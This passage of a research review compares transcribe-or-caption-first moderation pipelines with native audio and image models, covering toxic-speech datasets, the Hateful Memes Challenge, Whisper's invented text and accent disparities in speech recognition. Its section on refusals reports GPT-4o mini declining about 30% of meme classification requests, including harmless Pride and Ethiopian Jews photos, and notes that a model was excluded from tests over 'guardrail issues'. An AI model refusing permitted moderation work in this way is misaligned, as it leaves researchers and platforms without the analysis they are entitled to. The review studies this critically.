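| Billa: sentiment (Gemini) | 88.4 | 85.8 | 90.4 | 80.2 |
| Jung and Choi: Korean questions | 72.3 | 67.8 | 76.1 | 72.5 |
| Choi and colleagues: smart-home commands | 98.3 | 60.2 | 99.3 | 65.8 |
| Choi and colleagues: commands for a commercial product | 89.7 | 44.8 | 90.2 | 55.3 |

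Speech recognition doesn't explain the disagreement, because all three studies used the same version of Whisper. The audio models are a more likely cause. Both studies that favour direct audio used Qwen2.5-Omni, which Billa did not test, and neither tested any other family of audio models. Qwen2.5-Omni may handle noise better than the models in Billa's study.

The tasks also differ in how much one misheard word matters. At 0 dB, Billa's cascade lost at most 4 points, while the smart-home cascade lost 38. A news item contains many clues to its topic, so a reader can guess it from a damaged transcript, but a short command may depend on a single word. In one example, speech recognition turned "Heat down" into "Feet down", and the cascade treated it as a request to deactivate feet, while the audio model got the command right.

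Korean has a similar problem because a single syllable often carries a whole unit of meaning. One transcription error changed a question about the Qing dynasty's calendar into one about the first dynasty. Jung and Choi found that stronger language models didn't overcome such errors. Warning the model that the transcript might contain errors didn't reliably help either.

A transcript normally keeps only the most likely version of each word. An audio model may retain the possibility that an unclear word was "heat", then choose it because it makes sense in a conversation about a heating system. A system that transcribes first could gain some of the same advantage by passing several candidate transcripts to the language model.

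In the Korean result, the audio model was better at the task even without transcription errors to avoid, so part of its lead does not come from hearing the speech directly. It scored 76.1% on clean speech, while the cascade's language model scored only 72.9% when given the original written questions. Noise still seems to matter, because the audio model's lead over the cascade grew from 4 points in clean audio to 10 at −10 dB. The voice-command evidence is stronger, because the two designs were almost equal there when both received correct text.

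None of these studies tests safety classification. The closest test is a set of spoken harmful requests that Shao and colleagues used, of which the cascade and their audio model each refused more than 98%. A short threat in noisy game chat probably resembles a voice command more than a news item, because changing "live" to "leave" can remove the threat. But audio models can also get exact words wrong. In one case, Qwen2.5-Omni turned a request for rap music into one for rock, although the transcript was correct. A similar mistake could matter a great deal when a rule depends on a particular slur.

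### Comparisons on toxic speech

The available comparisons on toxic speech are older or smaller, but they are closer to what a moderation system does. Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues (2021), in *DeToxy*, built a dataset of English utterances from existing speech collections. Three annotators labelled each utterance using both the recording and the transcript. The researchers then compared text and audio classifiers on a selection of about 20,000 utterances, a quarter of them toxic:

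| Input to the classifier | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Human transcript | 0.934 |
| Audio | 0.877 |
| Best machine transcript | 0.744 |

The comparison separates two ways a cascade can fail: the transcript omits the tone, or it gets the words wrong. A human transcript omits the tone as completely as a machine transcript does, yet the text classifier did very well with it. Most of the cascade's loss therefore came from errors in the words. The three speech recognition models had average word error rates between 27% and 43%, which is very high by current standards. Better speech recognition could have removed much of the audio classifier's lead.

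Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *MuTox*, used a newer system, Whisper, and reached a different result. Their dataset has 20,000 utterances each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. They trained a small classifier that takes speech or text, then tested it on recordings and on machine transcripts of the same clips. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random toxic clip gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5.

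| Language | Audio | Machine transcript |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Mandarin | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Dutch | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Average of 30 languages | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The two designs were almost equal on average, but they differed widely by language. The training data included about 22,000 written English comments, which may have helped with English transcripts. The audio design was also limited by its encoder, SONAR, which was designed to give speech and text similar embeddings when they have the same meaning. Such embeddings may contain little about tone, so the result is weak evidence that tone doesn't matter.

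The choice of clips also favoured text-based detection. Costa-jussà and colleagues used text classifiers to find likely toxic utterances for people to label, and they acknowledge that this may bias the dataset towards toxicity in the words. A menacing clip with an innocent transcript was unlikely to be in the sample except as one of the examples presumed harmless. Annotators could mark an aggressive tone or a raised voice as the source of toxicity, but only in the clips they received.

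Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTone*, came closer to measuring what tone adds. They collected 52,062 clips of Mandarin speech, and people who listened to the clips labelled about a third of them toxic. The researchers then trained the same kind of classifier on different combinations of features:

| Features | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 56.0% | 59.1% | 57.5% |
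| General audio features | 59.4% | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| Transcript and vocal emotion | 56.4% | 70.1% | 62.5% |
| Transcript, vocal emotion and general audio features | 64.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |

Adding vocal emotion to the transcript raised recall by 11 points without lowering precision. This is the best evidence among these studies that sound can improve the detection of toxic speech. All the feature sets did about equally well when specific words made the speech toxic, while the full combination of features did best on angry and sarcastic speech. The transcript did best on threats, but that result is uncertain because the dataset had only about 560 clips with a threatening tone.

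The size of the gain is hard to apply to a live service because nearly all the clips had transcripts that a text classifier had already scored as very likely to be toxic. This filter removed clips of polite words spoken in a menacing voice, where sound should help most, so the result would understate the value of sound. The filter also left the transcript classifier with mostly suspicious wording, which made it harder to tell insults from jokes by text alone and would exaggerate the value of sound.

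*Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes the missing cases. Of the 32,561 clips in its English dataset, 6,728 are toxic only because of how the speaker delivers the words. A classifier trained on the dataset identified between 92% and 98% of such clips in the three categories tested: sarcasm, horror and sexual content. General audio models did badly at recognising that the voice was the source of toxicity, with F1 scores of 20 out of 100 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 1 for GPT-4o Audio, compared with 83 for the trained classifier.

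For the synthetic part of the dataset, a language model wrote harmless sentences, and speech software read them in voices chosen to sound toxic. The trained classifier had an unusual advantage because it was both trained and tested on clips made this way, so it may have learned to recognise the synthetic voices as well as the harmful delivery. On DeToxy's recordings, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and harmless clips) was 72%, only 3 points ahead of GPT-4o Audio. The dataset shows that a transcript can miss everything that makes a clip toxic, but not how often this happens, and few services would ban sarcasm or a frightening voice anyway.

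In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested how audio-language models judge the safety of whole conversations. They made 24,000 unsafe versions of 100 harmless synthetic dialogues, each with one turn replaced. The models rated the dialogues from the transcript, the audio or both. Adding audio to the transcript helped some models, made some more cautious and interfered with the judgement of others. GPT-4o wrote the replacement turns to be unsafe in their wording, so the test had fewer cases in which only the voice could reveal the harm.

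## What images lose when they become text

Speech recognition is meant to transcribe every spoken word, but software that turns an image into text has to leave out most of the image. OCR extracts only the written words, a captioning model describes only what it has learned to describe, and answers to preset questions cover only what an engineer thought to ask about.

Consider an invented meme: a photo of a tortoise crossing a road, with the words "Our new delivery driver is on the way". The photo would suit a wildlife magazine and the sentence a company newsletter, but together they call the driver slow. Whether a text classifier can catch the insult depends on the conversion:

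| Conversion | What the classifier receives besides the written words | Can it catch the insult? |
|---|---|---|
| OCR alone | Nothing | No |
| OCR and a specific caption | "A tortoise crossing a road" | Yes |
| OCR and a vague caption | "A country road in summer" | No |
| OCR and a question about people | "There are no people in the picture" | No |
| OCR and a question about animals | "A tortoise" | Yes |

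### The Hateful Memes Challenge

Early evidence on how much the picture matters was misleading. In *Hate Speech in Pixels*, Sabat, Canton Ferrer and Giro-i-Nieto (2019) trained classifiers on about 5,000 memes. Accuracy was 83.0% with the picture alone, 76.1% with OCR text alone and 83.3% with both. But the hateful memes came from Google searches such as "racist meme" and the others from Reddit, and their layouts tended to differ. As the researchers acknowledge, the picture classifier may have learned to recognise the layout.

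Researchers at Facebook designed a test to rule out many such shortcuts. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, built it as follows:

1. They collected more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States and narrowed them down to 162,000 memes.
2. They removed memes with nudity, calls to violence, slurs and some other violations, which left about 46,000.
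3. Annotators rebuilt memes from this set using licensed stock photos, keeping the original words and meaning.
4. Other annotators judged whether each new meme was hateful, meaning that it attacked people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability.
5. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for the smallest change to the picture, and the smallest change to the words, that would make it harmless.

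For the tortoise meme, the first change could swap in a photo of a van, and the second could swap in the sentence "Tortoises can live for more than 100 years". A classifier that receives only the words has to give the tortoise and van versions the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. A classifier that receives only the picture also gets one wrong when the sentence changes.

In the test set, 20% of the memes are harmless variants that share their words with a hateful meme. If each variant's original is also in the test set, a classifier that uses only the words can't get more than 80% right. A description of the picture raises this limit if it captures the relevant difference between the two pictures. Let s be the share of such variants and d the share of these pairs for which the description captures the difference. A cascade's accuracy is then at most

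1 − s(1 − d).

With OCR alone, d is zero and the limit is 80%. With captions that capture the difference in half of the pairs, the limit is 90%.

The classifiers of 2020 were well below either limit. Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would score 50%:

| What the judge used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 52–53% |
| Words only | 62.8% |
| Average of separate picture and text scores | 63.2% |
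| Picture and words processed together (best model) | 69.5% |
| Picture and words, judged by people | 84.7% |

Averaging the two separate scores was barely better than using the words alone, so hybrids that classify the picture and the words separately and then combine the results may also gain little. In the tortoise meme, the picture and the sentence would both get low scores, and no rule for combining two low scores can recover the insult. The software has to consider the two together, either by using a native model or by giving a text model a description of the picture alongside the words.

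Kiela and colleagues chose the proportions of each kind of meme in the Hateful Memes Challenge, so it doesn't show how often memes on a real platform depend on the combination of image and text. They also found that when one of the two was hateful by itself, it was nearly always the text. But they had already removed nudity and other serious violations, so this finding is weak evidence of how often a picture is harmful by itself.

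Facebook later held a competition with a new test set of 2,000 memes. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the test set included extra harmless variants that the organisers chose because they fooled VisualBERT, one of the best models in the original study. *Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) points out that the winning team still exploited a statistical bias from how Facebook built the dataset.

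### Memes found online

The challenge also supplied each meme's words as text, so nobody had to run OCR. Kirk and colleagues tested what happens without this help. They took models trained on the challenge and ran them on challenge memes with the supplied text, on the same memes with OCR text, and on memes from Pinterest with OCR text. The scores are F1:

| Model | Challenge, supplied text | Challenge, OCR text | Pinterest, OCR text |
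|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Average of separate picture and text scores | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Picture and words processed together | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Classifier on CLIP image features | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

Only the first two columns isolate the effect of OCR, because the memes and labels are the same in both. OCR errors lowered the words-only model's score by about a fifth. The averaging model's score fell only a little with OCR but much more on the Pinterest memes, so something else about those memes must have mattered. One difference is the format. About 15% of the Pinterest memes were just text and 7% were screenshots, while the challenge had few of either.

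The Pinterest results are less certain because the labels came from search terms. Memes found by searching for "sexist memes", for example, were labelled hateful, and those found by searching for "wholesome" ones were labelled harmless. Kirk and colleagues also ran the classifiers with an OCR program that had not done best on Pinterest memes in their comparison.

The most reliable classifier used no extracted text. It was a simple classifier on top of CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP may have recognized some of the written words from the pixels. Newer multimodal models read text in images well enough that *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (Van and Wu, 2025) could test them without a separate OCR step. Such a model could also extract the words for a cascade, so poor OCR is becoming a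 weaker argument against converting to text.

### Caption systems that matched native classifiers

A good description can make up for much of what OCR leaves out. Cao, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification*, introduced PromptHate, which turns the whole meme into text:

1. OCR extracts the words, and another program paints over them in the picture.
2. A captioning model describes the picture.
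3. Other software adds tags for the things in the picture and the apparent race and gender of any people.
4. A language model, RoBERTa, receives all this text along with one harmless and one hateful example. It completes the sentence "It was ___" with "good" or "bad".

After training on the challenge's memes, PromptHate had an accuracy of 73.0%, or 70.6% with a smaller version of RoBERTa. The best competing multimodal model, DisMultiHate, scored 71.3%, or 71.6% with a larger language model. The two designs performed similarly, and the size of the language model mattered about as much as the choice of design.

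PromptHate depended heavily on the tags. In *Pro-Cap*, Cao, Hee and colleagues (2023) tried to replace them with set questions. A multimodal model, BLIP-2, described the picture and then answered questions about the race, gender, religion, nationality and disabilities of any people, and about any animals. It also had to confirm that the picture contained a person or an animal, so that the system could discard answers about people who weren't there. The results show how much each kind of text contributed:

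| Text added to the meme's words | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (smaller language model) | 57.1% |
| Plain caption | 67.8% |
| Answers to set questions | 72.3% |
| Plain caption and tags | 73.0% |
| Answers to set questions and tags | 75.1% |

The strongest native model in the comparison, ALBEF, scored 70.6%, or 71.7% with the tags. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2020 scores. The labels of the original test set were not public, so the comparison used a different set of 500 memes.

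The questions account for only part of the improvement over a plain caption. With BLIP-2's general description and no questions about people or animals, the system scored 70.1%, so about half of the gain came from using a better captioning model.

The mistakes show what descriptions miss. One racist meme in PromptHate's test relied on a picture of a woman biting or eating a dog, but the caption, "portrait of a young woman with her pet dog", left out the action that made the meme racist.

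Asking a fixed set of questions can introduce errors, because a model will answer even when the picture doesn't contain the answer. BLIP-2 answered that a laughing, bearded man in one meme's photo was Muslim and came from Egypt, and the classifier flagged the meme, which was harmless. Cao and colleagues suggest that the classifier was trained on so many hateful memes about Muslims that it treated any mention of Muslims as a sign of hate.

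Converting an image to text before classifying it can produce correct decisions for bad reasons. For one anti-Muslim meme, BLIP-2's answers described a black cat on a tiled floor, a black person, and a man with a clock on top of his head. The classifier still flagged the meme correctly, probably because the answers also contained "Islamic" and "Muslim". The description would have been nearly useless to a moderator checking the decision.

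Some captioning models leave out identity because of their safety training. *Read as You See* (2025) notes that they often refer to "a person" or "some people" to avoid bias. This is sensible in a general assistant but unhelpful for moderation, where the target's race or religion may decide the case. The paper's system therefore uses separate questions about identity. In *SAFE-MEME*, Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty (2024) describe a similar problem with a picture of forced labour, which the model described as people "engaged in agricultural activities". They had to correct the description by hand.

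### Questions that depend on the meme

Anaissi, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Understanding Hateful Contents in Memes Through Captioning and Visual Question-Answering*, let a language model choose the questions for each meme:

1. OCR extracts the words, and a language model describes the picture.
2. One GPT model writes a broad question about the meme, and another answers it. If the answer contains signs of hate, the first model asks follow-up questions about them.
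3. The system searches a database for similar memes that already have labels, which it groups by the kind of hate, such as race or religion.
4. It uses the words, description, answers and retrieved examples to reach a verdict.

The full system was right 73.5% of the time on the Facebook dataset, compared with 69.5% for GPT-4o mini, a general multimodal model. Removing the questions about the picture lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, to 72.0%. Changing the database to retrieve written explanations instead of grouped examples lowered it much more, to 59.2%, about the same as a classifier that used only the words.

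This is weak evidence that converting to text beats a native model. The labelled examples may have given the system an advantage over GPT-4o mini. The paper's scores for older models are also lower than those in the original challenge. For example, one version of VisualBERT scored 64.7% in the paper and 69.5% in the challenge, a larger difference than the new system's lead over GPT-4o mini.

### When a model refuses to judge

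A native model can misunderstand a meme even with access to the whole thing. Van and Wu showed GPT-4o a hateful meme of a couple dancing, with a caption about converting a dishwasher into a weed eater. GPT-4o described both parts correctly but called the meme lighthearted, missing the sexist joke in which "dishwasher" appears to stand for a woman. The failure was in interpretation, and a text model with a perfect description could have made the same mistake. Van and Wu got better results with a longer prompt that defined hate speech and told the model to consider the picture and words separately and together.

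Sometimes a model gives no verdict. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to explain and classify 487 memes from the challenge, and it refused 144 of them, or about 30%. They then sent the image from each refused meme with a neutral request to analyse it. The model refused 72 of these and answered the other 72.

Selvanayagam and Kurti conclude that OpenAI's safety system filters pictures and text separately, and that these filters stop the model before it can process the two together. If so, the filters bring back the problem the challenge was designed to expose. A reference to a "blast" can be a racist joke about terrorism beside one picture and a party invitation beside another, but a filter that checks only the words can't distinguish them.

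The refusals are well documented, but the evidence for two separate filters is weaker. Selvanayagam and Kurti never sent the text by itself. They attributed 72 refusals to the text by elimination, but the combination of text and image, or the request to look for hate, could also have caused them. They may not have tested the images by themselves either, because the challenge's image files show the memes with the words printed on them, and they don't describe removing the words.

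Whatever the cause, many of the refusals were mistakes. The study counted every refusal as a verdict of "hateful", and its totals of 113 correct flags and 104 false ones appear to include them. Even if all 113 correct flags were refusals, the other 31 of the 144 refused memes would have been harmless. The model refused neutral photos of a Pride parade and of Ethiopian Jews. A platform that treated refusals as violations would remove harmless posts about groups that hate speech rules are supposed to protect.

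### Multimodal models in 2026

Newer models do much better on the challenge. *Yuvion VL* (2026), from Alibaba's security division, compares the company's own moderation model with general models on memes and on images that are harmful by themselves:

| Test | Yuvion VL (32B) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 79.8 | 82.3 | 81.4 | 78.6 | 74.0 |
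| Unsafe images (UnsafeBench) | 89.5 | 81.5 | 52.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| Harmful objects (HOD) | 98.9 | 14.4 | 56.7 | 32.1 | 32.4 |
| Flags that pose a risk | 98.3 | Not reported | 54.3 | 95.6 | 50.5 |

The best score on Hateful Memes, from Alibaba, is close to the 84.7% that people achieved in 2020. The two aren't directly comparable, because Alibaba used the later competition's test set, which has extra variants, while the human judges saw the original one. The models also received each meme's words as text, as in the original challenge, so OCR errors don't affect their scores.

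Specialised training helped Yuvion VL, which is built on Qwen3-VL. It scored about 8 points higher on Hateful Memes than the Qwen3-VL model of the same size, which scored 71.5, but two general models still beat it. Its large leads are on images that can be judged from the picture alone.

Yuvion VL's lead on harmful objects is less impressive than it looks. The test set appears to contain only harmful images, so a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The prompt didn't list which objects counted as "harmful, unsafe, or inappropriate", so a general model could reasonably call an ordinary picture of, say, a knife safe. Yuvion VL's training data included about 9,400 other images from the same collection, which could have taught it what the benchmark counts as harmful. The flag test is Alibaba's own and reflects the company's rules.

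Refusals were still a problem. Alibaba left Claude Opus 4.6 out of its internal tests, including the one on flags, because of "guardrail issues".

A second test suggests that training on a dataset's labelling standard can matter more than direct access to the picture. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested general models available in April 2026 on 354 memes about COVID-19, without training them for the task. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78.8% of the time, compared with 65% for calling every meme harmless. On this dataset's test set, also of 354 memes, PromptHate with Pro-Cap's answers scored 83.3% in 2023. It used far weaker models and had no direct access to the picture at the final step, but it had trained on about 3,000 memes labelled to the same standard. Developers have released stronger general models since April, so the comparison may already be out of date.

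Some researchers now focus on the missing knowledge. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) trains a multimodal model first on background knowledge, then on detecting hate, and finally on the boundary between hateful and harmless memes. The paper reports the best results so far on three public benchmarks.

### Which harms survive conversion

For each kind of harm, the conversion has to preserve something different:

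| Harm | What has to happen for it to survive |
|---|---|
| A slur or threat in a screenshot | OCR gets the words right |
| An insult made by words and picture together | The description includes the detail that connects them |
| An attack based on who is in the picture | The description gives the person's apparent race, religion or gender |
| A banned symbol | The describing model notices the symbol and knows what it is |
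| Nudity or gore | The description conveys how explicit the picture is |

About 23% of the Pinterest memes were screenshots or pictures of text, for which OCR is usually enough. For insults that depend on the combination of image and text, the caption systems of 2023 matched the native classifiers of the time, so a cascade is a reasonable choice if its descriptions are specific enough. A cascade can also easily include the post in which the meme appeared, because that is already text. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) tests models on 2,455 memes with and without the accompanying post, which provides a way to measure the value of this context.

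Symbols are harder because they can be small. Alibaba's example is a phone's home screen with a tiny emblem of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo. "A phone showing its home screen" would be a correct caption, but no text classifier could find the violation in it. Asking the captioning model about symbols helps only if it can recognise the emblem, and some people shrink or distort symbols to evade detection. But once a model has named the symbol, a text classifier can help decide whether it appears in a history lesson or in propaganda.

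Moderating nudity and gore relies most on the picture itself. A caption can mention a naked man or a wounded soldier, but moderation rules often depend on how much is visible, how graphic it is, and whether the setting is medical, artistic or sexual. A captioning model that reported all this reliably would be doing most of what an image classifier does. The caption systems' results on the Facebook memes don't show whether a captioning model can do this, because Kiela and colleagues removed nudity before building the dataset. A platform that has to catch such images therefore needs a native image classifier, even if it uses a cascade for memes.

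## Transcription errors and the speakers they affect

Even a perfect transcript of "I know where you live" leaves out the speaker's tone. Speech recognition can also get the words wrong, a separate problem that more accurate recognition can fix.

One wrong word in a transcript can reverse a moderation decision. If a player says "I'm not going to hurt you" and speech recognition drops "not", the text classifier receives a threat. Dropping "to" instead would leave the meaning unchanged. Both transcripts have one error in six words, a word error rate of about 17%, so the rate alone doesn't show which error could get a player banned. Errors can also hide abuse, as when "I'm going to hurt you" is transcribed as "I'm going to hear you".

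Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, collected transcription errors from Google's and Amazon's transcripts of about 7,000 videos on children's YouTube channels. "Crab" became "crap", and "brave like Heracles" became "rape like heracles". For Ryan's World, a popular channel with 1,437 videos, they counted 383 highly inappropriate words in Amazon's transcripts and 9 in Google's. The counts come from a word list, so speakers may have said a few of these words, but that can hardly explain the difference between the two services.

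False alarms harm the speaker, and missed abuse harms the listeners. If people mostly play with others from their own region, those with an accent that speech recognition handles badly could face both more false alarms and less protection from one another.

### Unequal word error rates

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues found that commercial speech recognition made almost twice as many errors for Black Americans as for white Americans. They ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers through services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The error rate exceeded 50% in 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

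Pronunciation seems to have been the main cause. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, and public language models predicted the Black speakers' words somewhat better than the white speakers'. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) give examples of software returning the wrong word when people pronounce "pen" like "pin" or leave off the last consonant of "test". Average error rates were 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers, but the study had only 16 speakers and tested the software in 2022.

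A short threat may depend on every word. If errors fell independently, the chance of transcribing all n words correctly at a word error rate of e would be roughly

(1 − e)ⁿ.

At the 2020 rates, a five-word threat would be transcribed without error about 12% of the time for a Black speaker and 35% for a white speaker. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Speech recognition has improved a lot since then. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine openly available models. To compare ethnic groups, they used about 26,000 clips of people in the United States reading the same set of sentences, so differences in word choice could not affect the results. To compare accents, they used a different collection of people reading aloud. Four of the models had these word error rates:

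| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | US accent | Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3 speech recognition (1.7B) | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| Canary-Qwen (2.5B) | 4.9% | 11.7% | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| Granite-Speech (8B) | 7.6% | 12.1% | 10.6% | 12.9% |

All nine models had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any of the other six ethnic groups, although the confidence intervals for Black and white speakers overlapped for Whisper large-v3. The Qwen3 model made three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, the largest ratio in the table, but it was also the most accurate of the nine for Black speakers. A company that chose a model by this ratio alone could therefore choose one that is less accurate for everybody.

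By the same rough formula, the Qwen3 model would transcribe a five-word threat perfectly 64% of the time for Black speakers and 87% of the time for white speakers. Both figures are far better than in 2020, but the gap is still about 23 percentage points. The comparison is loose because speech read aloud is easier to transcribe than interviews, and game chat is probably harder than either.

Oddly, Whisper large-v3 did worse on Indian accents than two smaller Whisper models, which had error rates of 13.2% and 17.6%. About half of large-v3's errors were inserted words. It also transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". AudioGuard and many of the research cascades in earlier sections use some version of Whisper.

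Newer transcription systems have not reliably closed the gap in error rates between accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, it measured the gap between a standard American or British accent and the accent with the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, depending on the set, and only two sets showed statistically significant evidence that it had shrunk.

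These gaps are larger than most speakers would face because they come from the worst accent in each set. The systems also had different purposes. Meta's MMS, which was built to cover many more languages, had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier Whisper model's for one set of speakers with a Nkore accent, from Uganda. Few companies would replace Whisper with MMS for English, but a company that changes its speech recognition system should retest it by accent, because accuracy can improve on average while falling sharply for some speakers.

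Results look better in quiet or artificial conditions. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports word error rates between 5.8% and 9.1% for the audio-language models OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni across all the accents tested, but the voices were synthetic. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on recordings paired with still pictures of faces. In quiet audio, the model's error rate was 9.8% for Indian accents and 8.2% for American ones. With other voices talking in the background, the rates rose to 38% and 24%. A company that tests accents only in quiet recordings could therefore miss a gap that appears in live voice chat.

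### Words that nobody said

Speech recognition systems can also add whole sentences that nobody said. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview clips through Whisper in spring 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text. After one speaker's sentence about a boy taking an umbrella, for example, Whisper added a passage about someone with a "terror knife" who killed a number of people.

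The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful, but their definition was broader than most moderation policies. It included made-up names and phrases such as "Thank you for watching!", which could mislead a reader about who was speaking. Violence, sexual innuendo and stereotypes appeared in 19% of the invented passages, or about one in 375 of all transcripts. If a text classifier flagged all of these, the transcription errors alone would account for about a quarter of the false positives allowed at a 1% rate.

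Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from other speakers. Long pauses made this more likely, and people with aphasia pause more. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that very old people and non-native speakers could have the same problem, though they did not test this.

The researchers' 1.4% figure is probably an undercount, because they looked for text that changed between two runs and would have missed invented text that appeared in both. By December 2023, Whisper invented text on only 12 of the 187 clips where it had done so before. Services from five other companies invented nothing on the same clips. But the researchers had selected these clips because Whisper failed on them, so the other services may still invent text on different clips.

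Whisper most often invents text when nobody is speaking. Word error rate can't measure this problem because it divides errors by the number of words spoken, which here is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.9% on a different set of such clips in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026).

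In the 2025 experiment, much of the invented text was harmless phrases, such as repeated acknowledgements and lines resembling subtitles. If someone blasts a siren into a microphone, the text classifier may therefore receive a polite remark and pass it. A moderator who checks only the transcript would have a false record of what happened.

Engineers can reduce the problem in several ways. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal numbers while it ran, which cut the rate from 86.9% to 27.3% with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes a list of common inventions that software can find and remove. Such a list would do little against a one-off passage like the one about the knife. A speech detector that discards clips without speech would prevent many inventions but would also discard the siren.

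### False alarms on mentions of groups

Even a perfect transcript can lead to unequal verdicts, because text classifiers have biases of their own. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Classifiers can also learn to treat a word such as "gay" as a sign of abuse because it appears often in abusive training examples.

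*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to the audio reduces false alarms of this kind. The Meta-led team used the 1,954 English and Spanish test clips from MuTox, the dataset of toxic and harmless speech described earlier. For each language, three of the researchers labelled which clips were toxic and which groups the clips mentioned, then discussed the cases they disagreed on. They also corrected the automatic transcripts, 21% of which were wrong.

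The team compared four classifiers. Two of them were versions of the MuTox classifier, which its developers had trained on both speech and text:

| Classifier | Input | False positive rate | Change when a clip mentions a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETOX, a list of toxic words | Transcript | High | Rises |
| Detoxify, trained on written comments | Transcript | Low | Falls |
| MuTox without audio | Transcript | High | Rises |
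| MuTox with audio | Audio and transcript | Low | Falls |

The two MuTox versions provide the most direct evidence about audio. The version without audio had more false alarms on clips that mentioned women or Muslims than on clips that mentioned no group. The version with audio had fewer on clips that mentioned women and none on clips that mentioned Muslims. Both had more false alarms on clips that mentioned Black people, and even more on clips that mentioned white people, but the increases were smaller with audio.

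Despite these improvements, MuTox with audio had the lowest F1 score of the four classifiers. Its precision was much higher than that of the version without audio, so its recall must have been lower. The researchers had set the thresholds on separate clips to give all four classifiers the same precision, but precision still differed on the test clips. MuTox with audio may therefore have raised fewer false alarms partly because it flagged fewer clips. That alone would not explain why mentioning a group raised the false positive rate in one version and lowered it in the other.

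Detoxify also had few false alarms, although it received only the transcript. An operator may therefore be able to reduce this bias by choosing a better text classifier, without using audio. MuTox with audio also received the transcript, so the experiment doesn't show how a classifier that works from sound alone would perform.

Neither Detoxify nor MuTox with audio flagged any of the 48 clips that the annotators could not classify. With so few clips, the true flag rate could still be as high as about 6%. Counting a flag on such a clip as a false alarm is also debatable, since a platform might want a moderator to listen to it.

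When Bell and colleagues gave the text-based classifiers the corrected transcripts, overall F1 scores improved, but false alarms on group mentions hardly changed. They conclude that improving the classifier would reduce this bias more than improving the transcription. This is reasonable for the bias they measured, which depends on whether someone mentions a group, as in "My sister is Muslim," and not on who is speaking.

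The study has no results by speakers' accent or race, so it does not show that transcription errors affect all speakers equally. The researchers also told annotators not to guess a speaker's background. An average over all clips could hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose that 5% of clips come from speakers with an accent that speech recognition handles badly, and that correcting the transcripts cuts the false positive rate on those clips from 6% to 2%. The overall false positive rate would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

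The clips were also unusual in that they lasted only two to eight seconds and many came from sermons or Bible readings. The researchers ran no significance tests and call the work exploratory. They also note that better transcription might help more in languages where speech recognition is weaker than in English and Spanish.

### Native classifiers by language and accent

A native classifier avoids transcription errors when it is in use, but it can still work better for some speakers than for others. Roblox has published results by language for the second and third versions of its voice classifier. It set the thresholds to give a false positive rate of 1% in each language, so differences between languages appear mainly in recall:

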